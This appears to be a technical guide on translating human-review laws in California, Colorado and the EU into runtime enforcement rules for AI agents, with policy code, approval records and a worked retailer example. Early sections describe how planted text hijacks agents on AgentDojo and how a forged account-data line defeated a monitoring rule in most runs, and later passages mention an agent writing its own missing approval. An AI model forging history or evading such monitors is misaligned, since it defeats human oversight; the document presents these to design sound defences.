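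A content-semantic policy depends on what a text means. Colorado requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence. Software can test whether the reviewer's notes are empty, but judging whether they address the job application requires interpreting them. A company can use a language model for this, but the model will make some errors. Rules that check only the structure of events do poorly on such problems. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules of this type on R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records, and found that they flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records were unsafe because of their content, such as bad advice or leaked private details.

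Rules about history also need a record in which the required earlier events can appear. The study ran a monitoring program over recorded runs from public tests of agent security. It used five general rules, each of which required an earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as deleting a file or paying someone. On AgentDojo, a test in which planted text tries to hijack the agent, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs. But no AgentDojo run contained an approval, because the user sends only one message, at the start, and has no later turn in which to approve anything. The rules therefore flagged every risky action, just as an action-local rule would have done.

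τ-bench, a customer-service test, requires the agent to ask before it changes anything. There, 52.5% of the runs contained a user's permission before the change. A company that wants a rule about earlier approval therefore has to check that its process gives someone a chance to approve, and that its systems record the answer. Kekatos and colleagues list twelve fields that each event should carry, including the time, the actor, the object, an approval identifier and the state of the system before and after. None of the three security datasets they examined had real timestamps, so they tested the time limits on logs they had written themselves. Those tests demonstrate what the logic can express, and say little about how often such rules would help in practice.

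An attacker can also forge the history that a rule checks. One rule in the study flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule raised alarms on 24% of harmless banking runs instead of 44%, but it caught 70.0% of successful attacks instead of 79.2%. The researchers then planted one line, in the format of account data, that presented the attacker as a known payee. The line defeated the rule in 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. When they changed the monitor to trust only values returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, the forgery stopped working, and the rule detected as many attacks as before.

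Approvals need the same protection. An email that reads "HR has approved case D-118" should not count as an approval. The enforcement point should query the approvals system directly and accept only that system's reply.

### Tracking data across several agents

A UK employer needs to know whether an agent's dismissal decision used health data, because that can determine whether a person must take part before the decision is made. Suppose one agent reads sickness records and writes a summary, a second uses the summary to rank staff, and a third calls `terminate_employment`. The third agent's call contains only an employee number, so the call alone doesn't show whether health data was used.

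FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, can follow the data through all three agents. It records each message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE traces these links backwards and applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language developed for databases. The employer's rule might be:

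```
UsesHealthData(e) :- HealthRecord(e).
UsesHealthData(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), UsesHealthData(d).
Deny(a) :- Dismissal(a), UsesHealthData(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line marks the sickness record. The second passes the mark to any event that depends on a marked event, so the mark reaches the summary, the ranking and the dismissal. The third blocks a marked dismissal that has no approval. As in Cedar, a denial overrides a permission. The company's chosen default applies if the rules produce neither. Datalog treats any fact that it cannot find or derive as false. A missing approval therefore blocks the dismissal, but a sickness record that nobody has labelled as one gets no mark to pass on.

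FORGE treats a model's message as depending on everything in the conversation the model received, even parts that had no influence on it. If an agent opens one employee's sickness record and then handles ten other dismissals in the same conversation, the rule holds all ten. Starting a new conversation for each employee would avoid much of this over-blocking. If a link is missing from the record, the rule can't take that part of the history into account and may let through an action it should hold.

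Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a group of agents that searches drug labels held by the FDA, the US drug regulator, for side effects. The policy required a supervisor's approval before an agent read the labels. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents read them 40 times without approval. With FORGE, they never did. They answered every question correctly in both conditions. Each approval covered only the session in which the agent obtained it, so a newly started agent had to ask again. The agents obtained approval by calling a registration tool, so the experiment tested whether the steps came in the right order, not whether a person reviewed anything.

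The average trial took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 without it. On AgentDojo, rules about the origin of data reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. Like any enforcement point, FORGE misses actions that bypass it, such as a network connection that the agent opens directly.

### What a monitor cannot enforce by stopping things

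All of these rules work by releasing a call or stopping it. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out the limits of this approach for a monitor that watches a program's steps and terminates the program when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which have the form "this bad thing never happens".

The result holds because the monitor has access to only one run of the program, and only to the steps already taken. If the run so far breaks the policy, the monitor has to stop it, because no later step is guaranteed to repair the violation. The monitor also has to make that decision after a finite number of steps, so every violation must become irreparable at a definite point in the run.

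An agent breaks the rule "No dismissal without prior approval" at a definite moment, when it dismisses someone without approval. But "Every worker who asks for a review eventually gets one" is never definitely broken, because an answer could still arrive however long the worker has waited. Adding a deadline creates a definite moment of violation, but Basin, Jugé and colleagues point out in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) that the monitor still cannot enforce the deadline, because it cannot stop time from passing. The monitor can enforce a waiting period, for example by blocking the agent from retrying a dismissal for three days after a reviewer refuses it.

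The limit also applies to an enforcement point that refuses individual calls and lets the agent continue. Basin and colleagues describe a version of their monitor that answers each request with "permit" or "deny", much as a policy engine does. Software that can also act, such as by sending a reminder or assigning another reviewer, can do more than Schneider's monitor, but it still cannot make the reviewer read the file.

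Schneider also excludes policies that depend on a comparison with other possible runs. For example, whether one piece of information influenced another depends on what would have happened if the first had been different. FORGE avoids this problem by enforcing a stricter rule that treats every possible influence as real. Colorado's requirement that a reviewer "does not default to the system output" seems to raise the same problem. It depends partly on what the reviewer would have decided if the agent had recommended the opposite, which the record of one case does not show.

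A safety property also says nothing about over-blocking. An enforcement point that refused every dismissal would satisfy "no dismissal without prior approval" perfectly.

### How to represent an approval

The dismissal rule reads an approval as a single field, true or false. Before it sets that field, the enforcement point should check a fuller record, for example:

```
approval    A-2093
tool        terminate_employment
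arguments   employee_id=4417, case_id=D-118, last_day=2026-12-31
given by    m.osei, as HR reviewer
given at    2026-12-03 10:12
expires     2026-12-04 10:12
used at     (empty)
```

The approval covers these exact arguments. If the agent changes the last day of work to 7 December, it needs a new approval. Kekatos and colleagues propose the same for payments, where an approval would cover one payee and one amount, but they could not test this because the recorded runs lacked the necessary fields. If the agent has to produce the call again after the approval, it may word the dismissal letter slightly differently, and the new call would not match the approved one. The enforcement point can avoid this by storing the original call and running that one.

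The reviewer's name and role should come from the company's identity system. The record keeps the role the reviewer held when approving the dismissal, because a reviewer who changes departments may look unqualified a year later. The check should also reject an approval from the manager who requested the dismissal.

An expiry time limits how long an approval can be used after the facts change. But if the employee sends in a doctor's letter an hour after the approval, the approval remains valid for another 23 hours. The company can prevent this by cancelling any unused approval when somebody adds to the file.

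If each approval can be used only once, the March approval cannot release a second dismissal in September. Evaluating a Cedar policy changes nothing outside it, so the enforcement point has to record that an approval has been used. It should fill in "used at" in the same indivisible step that releases the call. Otherwise, two identical calls that arrive together could both be released on one approval. If the personnel system crashes after the call is released, the approval has been used but the employee may not have been dismissed. Someone has to check whether the dismissal took effect before the agent tries again.

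### What agent frameworks provide

Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, already handle much of the pausing and resuming. In OpenAI's library, a developer adds `needsApproval: true` to a tool, and the run pauses before each call to that tool until someone approves or rejects the call. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that this also works if the call comes from an agent that another agent started. The request appears in the outer run, so the company can show all requests in one place.

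By default, an approval in OpenAI's Python library covers one call, identified by its ID, which is close to a single-use approval of exact arguments. The option `always_approve=True` extends the approval to every later call to the same tool for the rest of the run. If a developer connects that option to the Approve button and the agent is working through a list of forty dismissals, the first click approves all forty.

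A paused run can stay in a database for a long time. OpenAI advises developers to save a version marker with it, because the model, the prompt or the tools may change in the meantime. For example, an agent might propose a call to a tool that only drafts dismissal letters, and a reviewer might approve it, but by the time the run resumes, the tool may have been changed to send them.

LangChain, another widely used framework, takes a list of tools called `interrupt_on`. According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, a reviewer can approve, edit or reject a call to one of these tools, or respond to it with a message. Developers can restrict these choices for each tool. Editing comes closest to the power to "modify" a decision, which Colorado requires. Responding is meant for when the person does the tool's job, such as answering a question from the agent. LangChain warns developers not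 to use it for refusals, because the agent receives the message as a successful result. An agent that receives "No, give her a warning" as a successful result might go on to cancel the employee's building pass.

By default, LangChain collects all the held calls from one step of the model into a single request and matches the reviewer's decisions to the calls by their order. If the approval screen sorts employees by name and returns the answers in that order, LangChain can apply a refusal to the wrong employee. A per-call mode avoids this. LangChain also automatically approves tools that are not on the list, according to a comment in its source code reproduced by Supermodel Tools. If a developer later adds a tool called `end_contract` and forgets to list it, the agent can use it without review, whereas AWS's gateway would block it.

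Frameworks also differ in how long an approval request stays open. Cloudflare's `waitForApproval()` can wait for months without keeping the agent running. Cloudflare has a separate mechanism for calls in model-written code, where requests expire after a set time. A long wait suits a slow review, but the facts in the request may be out of date by the time someone answers.

The settings `needsApproval: true` and `interrupt_on` specify which tools need approval, but not who may give it. The company has to connect the approval screen to its own list of trained reviewers. Otherwise, anyone who can open the screen can approve a dismissal.

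## How is a human-review duty translated, step by step?

Koch proposes a method for turning a requirement into controls that is short enough to use in a design review. The team extracts the requirement from its source, rewrites it as a tuple (an ordered list of named entries), and scores how well software could enforce it while the agent runs. The team then assigns the requirement to a layer of the system and names the evidence and the person responsible for it. Koch wrote the method for management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which let a company choose its own wording. A statute's wording is fixed, so translating one also requires a lawyer's interpretation, a list of the tools that can produce the regulated effect, and a source for every fact.

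### Koch's tuple, rubric and procurement agent

Koch writes the tuple as κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. For the requirement that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders, it reads:

```
a   actor       procurement agent
x   action      create a purchase order
r   resource    vendor record
φ   condition   the vendor is on the approved list
δ   decision    allow or deny
ε   evidence    signed trace of the decision
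o   owner       procurement department
```

The team then scores the requirement on six criteria. It scores high if acting afterwards would be too late, if software can observe the relevant facts before the action, if someone can write the rule precisely, if applying the rule takes little social or ethical judgment, if a mistake would be hard to undo, and if the log would clearly show what happened and who was responsible. Koch calls the criteria heuristic and gives them no weights, so two teams could score the same requirement differently.

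Requirements that score high go to the runtime layer, where the enforcement point checks each call. Others go to the design layer, which determines which tools and credentials the agent has, or to assurance, Koch's term for audits, monitoring and incident reviews. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default. Many requirements need more than one of these.

Koch tries the method on an agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. One of the company's five requirements, that a person must approve purchases above 5,000 euros, scores high because the amount is in the order before the agent sends it, the threshold is a number, and the approval leaves a token, a name and a timestamp. The requirement that supplier ranking stay "fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low because it is too open-ended to encode as a check before each ranking. Koch leaves it to the ranking's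 designers, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. The other three requirements, which cover the list of approved vendors, access to procurement systems only, and a log from which someone can replay every change, score high or in between.

The approval rule translates well partly because Koch gave it an exact threshold. The 5,000 euros is illustrative and doesn't come from any standard, and laws on human review seldom give such a number. The ranking requirement might have scored better if it had been split into parts. Fairness needs judgment, but "contestable" can become a fairly definite process once a law specifies who may contest a decision and by when, as Colorado's does. Koch has not tested the method on a working agent, so the case shows how to apply it but not how often it gives the right answer.

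### From California's words to counsel's reading

Suppose a retailer gives a personnel agent six tools: `rank_candidates`, `reject_candidate`, `send_email`, `issue_warning`, `revoke_access` and `terminate_employment`. The retailer uses the agent for warehouse staff in California and for applicants to jobs in Colorado. By September 2027, California's SB 947 applies to the staff, and Colorado's SB 26-189 applies to the applicants unless a court has stopped it.

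The team should start from the signed text. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces it below a summary. The summary states that an employer may not let a system make dismissal decisions "without the worker's consent", but the statute has no consent provision. An engineer working from the summary might write a predicate called `worker_consented`, and the agent could then dismiss anyone who had ticked a consent box in an employment contract.

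A rule based on an old draft can be stricter than the law. The June version of the bill, which California's Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment (2026) analysed, required a reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". The signed version requires less. An employer may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must "direct a human to corroborate the decision", using the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use the output for the decision.

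Counsel has to decide what "primarily relies" means, because the statute does not define it. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts litigation over the definition. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the statute. (The clause refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, apparently a leftover from the earlier draft, and counsel assumes that it covers dismissals.) Because the burden of proof would then fall on the retailer, its counsel tells the team to treat every dismissal the agent proposes as relying primarily on the agent's output.

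This reading works for the hold but not for the notice. An employer that primarily relied on a system must tell the employee so in writing when it announces the decision. If the software sent that notice after every dismissal, it would sometimes be false, for example when a manager had decided on the dismissal before the agent scored anyone. Counsel therefore asks the reviewer to record in each case whether the employer primarily relied on the system, and the notice is sent only if it did.

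The word "corroborate" is also a problem because the signed text lets a reviewer work from the same data as the system, and checking a decision against that data won't reveal errors in it. The Assembly committee's analysis mentions a California software developer whom a system dismissed because of an error in its data. The system cut off his access to the office and his workstation without human involvement, and he lost three weeks' pay before the company corrected the mistake. A reviewer who checked only the system's record would have found a dismissal and a reason for it. Counsel therefore requires at least one document from outside the system's data. The law does not require this, so the team should label it in the rule as company policy. Otherwise a later engineer may mistake it for a legal requirement, or remove a real legal requirement along with it.

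### From Colorado's words to counsel's reading

In Colorado, the applicant's right to a review depends on whether a tool materially influenced the rejection. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the rules the state adopted in November 2026. The rules presume material influence if a tool produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer looks at it before or during the decision. In the rules' hiring example, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at the scores. The presumption still applies, though the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of their own review of the candidates. A manager who hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

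The retailer could collect such evidence for every rejection and argue that the law does not apply. Counsel prefers to treat every rejection as covered if the agent ranked the applicants for that job. According to National Law Review, the October draft of the rules applied the presumption only if the decision also matched the output. Counsel leaves that test out because the adopted example depends on whether the manager saw the score.

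The drawback is more paperwork. In one example from the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a tool picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the employer then sends notices to the other 77.

Colorado's October draft, as Mondaq describes it, covered applicants who live in Colorado and anyone a business in Colorado evaluates for an opportunity there. Counsel therefore includes a Wyoming resident who applies for a job in Denver. A business must offer a review only to the extent commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists potential harm, cost and the availability of qualified staff among the factors. The retailer decides to grant every request, so nobody has to encode those factors. Under the adopted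 rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. The October draft had allowed some tools to summarise or route information, but counsel reads the adopted wording as broadly as possible and keeps the agent away from any case under review.

### Listing the tools

The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) advises California employers to list every system that "scores, ranks, flags, schedules, or evaluates" workers, whether the employer built it or licenses it. For an agent, the team also has to check each tool the agent can call, to see whether a call could carry out or influence the regulated decision.

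| Tool | What a call does | Law it may engage | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `terminate_employment` | Ends the job and starts the final pay run | SB 947 | Hold until a reviewer files a report |
| `issue_warning` | Puts a formal warning on file | SB 947, as discipline | A copy of the same rule |
| `revoke_access` | Cancels the building pass and logins | SB 947, if the employee can no longer work | Take the tool away from the agent |
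| `rank_candidates` | Orders applicants by predicted fit | SB 26-189 | Allow, and save the ranking with its reasons |
| `reject_candidate` | Closes an application | SB 26-189 | Allow, and start the disclosure timer |
| `send_email` | Sends a message | Either, depending on the text | Limit the agent to templates that HR wrote |

Two of the treatments belong to Koch's design layer. The developer's case suggests that cancelling someone's access can amount to dismissal in practice, but the same tool also handles lost passes, so a rule would have to distinguish the two uses. A simpler option is for the personnel system to cancel the pass on the employee's last day, after the dismissal has gone through. Free-form email is even harder to check, since an agent can word "please don't come in on Monday" in many ways. With fixed templates, the agent can send an interview invitation or a shift reminder,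 and the personnel system sends dismissal letters. Koch likewise observes that a vendor list is far easier to enforce if the procurement agent has only procurement tools.

California's rule does not cover the two hiring tools. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that a broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have applied to hiring as well. Colorado's law excludes tools that only summarise or route applications, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. If the retailer later adds a tool that ends each summary with "strong match", that exclusion would probably not apply, and the team would have to add a row to the table.

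The ranking tool also has to save the details needed for the rejection notice, along with the order of names. The August draft required the notice to explain the tool's role, give specific reasons, and disclose any score and the data behind it. An employer that could not explain how the tool influenced the decision did not comply. If the tool doesn't save these details when it ranks the applicants, HR may be unable to reconstruct them a month later.

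### Tuple, score and layer for the dismissal duty

Written in Koch's form, the California duty reads:

```
actor       personnel agent
action      dismiss
resource    the job of an employee in California
condition   no report that corroborates this dismissal
decision    hold
evidence    the held call, the report and the final verdict
owner       head of HR
```

The entry for the condition covers both whether a report exists and whether the reviewer's reasoning in it is sound, and these score very differently. Software can look up whether the report exists before the call runs, the rule about it is crisp, and a wrongful dismissal is hard to undo, all of which favour runtime enforcement. The soundness of the reasoning scores low on observability, crispness and judgment. The team assigns the check for the report to the enforcement point and the reasoning to the reviewer, and asks internal audit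 to reread a sample of reports every quarter.

Koch asks whether any translated control preserves the original meaning or has narrowed a broad requirement "into a misleading heuristic". The danger here is that the retailer's managers come to treat the existence of a report as fulfilling the whole duty. The tuple does not prevent that, but naming the head of HR as owner makes someone accountable for the quality of the reports.

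### Predicates and their sources

Each condition now needs a definition that software can evaluate and a system that holds the fact.

| Predicate | True if | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `works_in_california` | The employee's work state is California, or the field is empty | Payroll |
| `report_matches` | A submitted report names this employee and this case | HR case system |
| `reviewer_listed` | The report's author was on the reviewers' list that day and did not request the dismissal | Identity system and case system |
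| `outside_document` | The report links to a document from outside the decision system's data | HR case system |
| `corroborated` | The reviewer chose this outcome on the form | HR case system |
| `colorado_application` | The applicant lives in Colorado, or the job is there | Application form and job posting |
| `review_open` | A review of this application exists and has no final outcome | Review register |

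The choice of data source can change whether the rule applies. If an employee works from home in Sacramento but belongs to an office in Nevada, the "office" field in the personnel system would exclude them, while the field that payroll uses for state tax would include them. Counsel chose the tax field so that the rule would cover such employees. For the same reason, an empty field counts as California, so some dismissals outside California will be held until somebody fills in the field.

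The agent supplies only the employee number and the case number, and the enforcement point looks up the other facts instead of relying on the agent's statements. The agent's account can read the case system but can't file a report there. Otherwise, an agent whose action was put on hold could try to write the missing report itself.

Two predicates encode company policy, because the statute requires "a human" and does not mention a list of reviewers or the manager who asked for the dismissal. The source of `colorado_application` needs a different label, because counsel took the wording from the October draft and has to compare it with the adopted rules.

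### One rule and one workflow

The dismissal rule combines the first five predicates:

```
rule      CA-DISMISS, from 2027-07-01
trigger   terminate_employment(employee_id, case_id, last_day)
scope     works_in_california(employee_id)
check     the latest report for case_id satisfies
          report_matches, reviewer_listed and outside_document
enforce   no such report           hold, and assign a reviewer
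          report, corroborated     allow this call once
          report, other outcome    block
```

The rule needs the third verdict because the statute bans using an output that the employer could not corroborate. If the rule only held the call, the agent's request would stay in the queue, and somebody might send it to a second reviewer hoping for a different answer. The block applies only to this case. The statute forbids the use of the output, so a manager with separate grounds for dismissal can open a new case that leaves out the score.

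Colorado's duty starts with a request from outside, which makes it a workflow with a rule attached:

```
workflow  CO-REVIEW
start     a rejected applicant asks for review, by any channel
open      a case with the application, the saved ranking
          and the date of the request
assign    a designated, trained reviewer who did not make
          the rejection
day 7     alert HR if nobody has confirmed the request
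day 38    alert HR if the reviewer has recorded no outcome
close     reviewer approves, modifies or overrides the
          rejection, gives reasons and tells the applicant

rule      CO-NO-AGENT
trigger   any agent call about application_id
check     review_open(application_id)
enforce   block
```

According to Staney, the deadlines are 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review. The workflow sends an alert three days before the confirmation deadline and another a week before the review deadline, because an alert on the last day leaves no time to act. It counts both periods from the day the request arrives, which gives the earliest possible deadlines.

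The August draft required at least two channels for requesting a review, open at any hour, and a person who monitors them and can process the requests. It accepted a personal link in the rejection notice as one of the channels. Such a link can contain the application number, so clicking it opens the right case without anyone's help. Applicants who telephone have no such link, and few will use the statute's words, so the retailer's call-centre staff need to be able to recognise a request for review.

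The second rule uses the application number, not the applicant's name, so the agent can still handle the same person's application for another job. However, the agent cannot produce a new ranking for the disputed job until the review ends, because the ranking would include the application under review. This delay matters for a job with several hundred applicants, and the team may prefer that the ranking tool leave out applications under review.

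### Three calls

In September 2027 the agent makes these calls:

```
09-07 09:14  terminate_employment(5120, D-204, 2027-09-30)    HOLD
09-07 11:40  reject_candidate(A-2206)                         ALLOW
09-16 15:05  send_email(A-2206, "application_update")         BLOCK
```

Employee 5120 packs orders in Fresno. The agent proposes the dismissal because a productivity system gives the employee a score of 61 against a target of 80. Payroll records show that the employee works in California, and the case system has no report for D-204, so the enforcement point holds the call and assigns it to a reviewer. The reviewer checks the maintenance log, which the productivity system does not use, and finds that the scanner at the employee's station was out of order for six shifts, so the score left out the work from those shifts. The reviewer marks the output as incomplete and records that the dismissal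 is "not corroborated", which changes the verdict from hold to block. If the log had shown nothing unusual and the supervisor's evaluations had agreed with the score, the enforcement point would have allowed the call once.

Application A-2206 comes from the Wyoming resident who wants the job in Denver. Colorado doesn't require human review before a rejection, so no rule delays it and the agent closes the application at once. Because the predicate `colorado_application` is true and the agent ranked the applicants for this job, the software saves the ranking and starts a 30-day timer for the disclosure on 7 October. HR sends the disclosure two days later with a personal link.

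On 14 September the applicant clicks the link and asks for a review. The workflow opens a case, with confirmation due by 24 September and an outcome by 29 October. On 16 September the agent, working through a list of applicants who have heard nothing for a week, tries to send A-2206 a standard update saying that the company has "completed its assessment". The enforcement point finds an open review and blocks the message. The update wasn't meant to mislead, but the applicant could easily have read it as the result of the review.

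### The evidence record

For the Fresno case the system stores:

```
case         D-204, employee 5120, Fresno
rule         CA-DISMISS, version 3
held         2027-09-07 09:14, with all arguments
output       score 61, target 80; agent's draft reasons
reviewer     l.tran, HR reviewer, trained 2027-06-11
opened       2027-09-07 13:02
submitted    2027-09-08 10:47
documents    maintenance log; evaluation of 2027-08-20
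reliance     primary
outcome      not corroborated: output incomplete
reasons      "Scanner at station 12 down for six shifts.
             Score counts them as idle time."
verdict      blocked 2027-09-08 10:47
```

Truyo, which sells AI governance software, recommends much the same fields: the reviewer's identity, timestamps, the evidence considered, information about the tool, the decision and a written justification. Recording the version of the rule would also be useful, because if the team later changes what counts as an outside document, an investigator needs to know which definition applied at the time.

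If a dismissal goes ahead, the record must also include copies of the letter and the notice. Under California's rule on proof, the employer must show that it complied with both the notice provisions and the duty to corroborate, so even a perfect report is not enough without the notice. The civil penalty is only 500 dollars per violation, but a faulty template would repeat the violation in every dismissal that used it, and a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

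Colorado's adopted rules suggest a few more fields for the hiring side. Staney lists the evidence that can rebut the presumption of influence, which includes a review of substantial information other than the output, enough time for that review, authority, subject expertise, and decisions in which the employer departed from the output. The retailer has chosen not to rebut the presumption, but it can change its mind about a particular job only if it has kept this information from the start.

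### Phrase by phrase

The table below covers the wording of both statutes and, for the last two Colorado entries, the adopted rules. "Encoded" means software checks or carries out the phrase itself. "Proxy" means software checks a recorded fact that usually accompanies what the phrase describes. "People" means a person has to judge. Most encoded phrases concern timing, form and the assignment of work, while nearly all the phrases about the quality of a review are left to people. Proxies need the most attention afterwards because each can be true when the legal phrase is not.

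| Statutory phrase | Treatment | In the retailer's system |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | | |
| "disciplinary or termination decision" | Proxy | A call to `terminate_employment` or `issue_warning` |
| "rely solely" | Proxy | No dismissal runs without a report |
| "primarily relies", for corroboration | Proxy | Every dismissal that the agent proposes counts |
| "primarily relied", for the notice | People | The reviewer records the answer |
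| "direct a human" | Encoded | The hold assigns a named reviewer |
| "corroborate the decision" | People | The rule reads only the outcome the reviewer chose |
| "corroborating or supporting information" | Proxy | The report links to at least one outside document |
| "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading" | People | The reviewer decides, and the rule enforces the finding |
| "shall not use the ADS output" | Proxy | The rule blocks this case, though a manager may remember the score |
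| "at the time the employer informs the employee" | Encoded | The letter and the notice leave together |
| "separate, stand-alone communication" | Encoded | The notice is a message of its own |
| "plain language" | People | HR writes the template |
| "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's data | People | HR answers each request |
| **Colorado** | | |
| "materially influences" | Proxy | The agent ranked the applicants for this job |
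| "adverse outcome" | Proxy | The application has the status "rejected", whoever set it |
| Disclosure within 30 days | Encoded | A timer starts with the rejection |
| "an opportunity for" review | Encoded | A logged request opens a case that the agent cannot close |
| "commercially reasonable" | Proxy | The retailer grants every request |
| Authority "to approve, modify, or override" | Proxy | The reviewer's account can save all three outcomes |
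| Training to conduct the review | Proxy | The reviewer's file shows a completed course |
| Considers "relevant, available primary evidence" | People | The case contains the application, and the reviewer has to read it |
| "does not default to the system output" | People | The reviewer judges each case, and audit rereads a sample |
| Information to understand the output | Proxy | The case contains the developer's instructions and the saved reasons |
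| AI "may not assist" | Proxy | The rule blocks this agent, but not a chatbot on the reviewer's phone |
| 10 days to confirm, 45 to finish | Encoded | Timers start when the request arrives |

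## How well does the rule's trigger match the decision the law regulates?

An approval rule takes effect only when the agent's call matches its trigger. Otherwise, the software never looks for a report, assigns a reviewer or starts a timer. A trigger specifies a tool and perhaps some arguments, while the laws regulate decisions and their effects on people. The regulated decision may come before the call that the rule holds for approval, go through a different tool, or involve no call at all.

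### A decision that comes before the refusal

The leading European case on timing is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA uses personal data to score how likely someone is to repay a loan, and sends that score to lenders. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

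The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that treating the score as a mere "preparatory act" would risk circumvention of Article 22 and leave a "lacuna in legal protection". Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that the duty therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

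Suppose a lender's agent calls `get_score` to request an applicant's score from a credit agency, then calls `refuse_loan`, and a rule pauses the second call until a loan officer approves it. If officers refuse almost everyone with a low score, the regulated decision has already happened when the agency produces the score, before the rule applies. The lender cannot pause that decision because the agency's software doesn't pass through the lender's enforcement point. Pausing `get_score` would achieve little, since the officer would have to approve the request before seeing the score.

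The lender can, however, reduce how much the refusal depends on the score. A rule could block `refuse_loan` until the file contains income documents and a payment history, which gives the officer something else to judge. The lender can also count how often officers refuse applicants with low scores. If they refused 496 of 500 last quarter, the lender would struggle to deny that it draws strongly on the score. This check belongs in a quarterly report because the Court set no percentage and the pattern can't be seen in a single call.

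It is less clear whether the judgment covers an employer whose own agent ranks applicants. The Court's reasoning about the loophole concerned three parties, and an employer that runs the whole process already has the duties under Article 22. The reasoning applies more easily if the employer buys its scores from an assessment company.

### When an output "materially influences" a decision in Colorado

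Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) reproduces SB 26-189's definition of "materially influence". A tool's output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and it affects the outcome. The listed ways of affecting the outcome include ranking, scoring and recommending. The law doesn't require anyone to find the one step at which the decision happened.

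In August 2026 the department offered two readings of "de minimis". Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it may be de minimis if independent factors played "a significantly larger role". If a manager gives an interview 70% of the weight and a score 30%, the score is not de minimis under the first reading, but the employer can argue that it is under the second. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, companies would find it easier to escape the Act under the second reading. The department chose that reading for its October draft, and Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the choice.

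Under both August versions, the department would also presume influence if the output concerned the individual, was consistent with the outcome, and either was reviewed by the decision-maker or screened what the decision-maker saw. The October draft kept this presumption. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* observed that this describes most software for screening applicants and ranking résumés. The October examples, which National Law Review (2026) summarises, included a list sorted from "strongest" to "weakest" with no numbers, so a predicate that checks only for a numeric score would miss it. In another example, an employer hires from a shortlist produced by a staffing company's tool. The employer remains responsible, although its own agent never called `rank_candidates`. To catch such cases, the employer has to record where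 each application came from.

Businesses objected most to the third condition, that the outcome match the tool's output. Crenshaw argued that it "conflates correlation with causation" and penalises accurate tools, because a reviewer who reaches the same answer independently still triggers the presumption. Arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose a manager rejects 80% of applicants without looking at the tool's output, and the tool independently recommends rejecting 80%. They would agree on rejecting 64% of applicants and accepting 4%, so 68% of the decisions would match although the tool had no influence. The lender's 496 refusals call for the same caution, because they might partly reflect sound scores.

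Consumer groups thought the draft too weak. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, had asked the department in July to close loopholes in the statute (EPIC, 2026). In October its counsel testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility", as EPIC reported after the hearing. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) records that some speakers wanted the test to depend on reliance on the tool, while others supported the presumption. One practical argument for the presumption is that a rejected applicant cannot find out how the manager used the score, whereas the employer can keep records of it. The presumption only makes the employer produce the evidence, without treating a match as proof of influence.

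The rules the department adopted in November no longer seem to require the decision to match the output. Neither the wording Staney quotes nor Barnes & Thornburg's summary contains that condition. The Chamber had asked the department to replace the condition with a test of independent review and authority. Without the condition, the presumption also covers decisions that go against the output, though an employer can use such a decision as evidence to rebut the presumption.

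The adopted version is easier to translate into software, which only has to check that the tool produced an output about this person and that somebody reviewed it. Programmers would have struggled to define "consistent" for a ranking. If a tool ranks 87 applicants and the manager interviews eight, rejecting number 60 is plainly consistent with the ranking, but it's unclear whether rejecting number 9 is.

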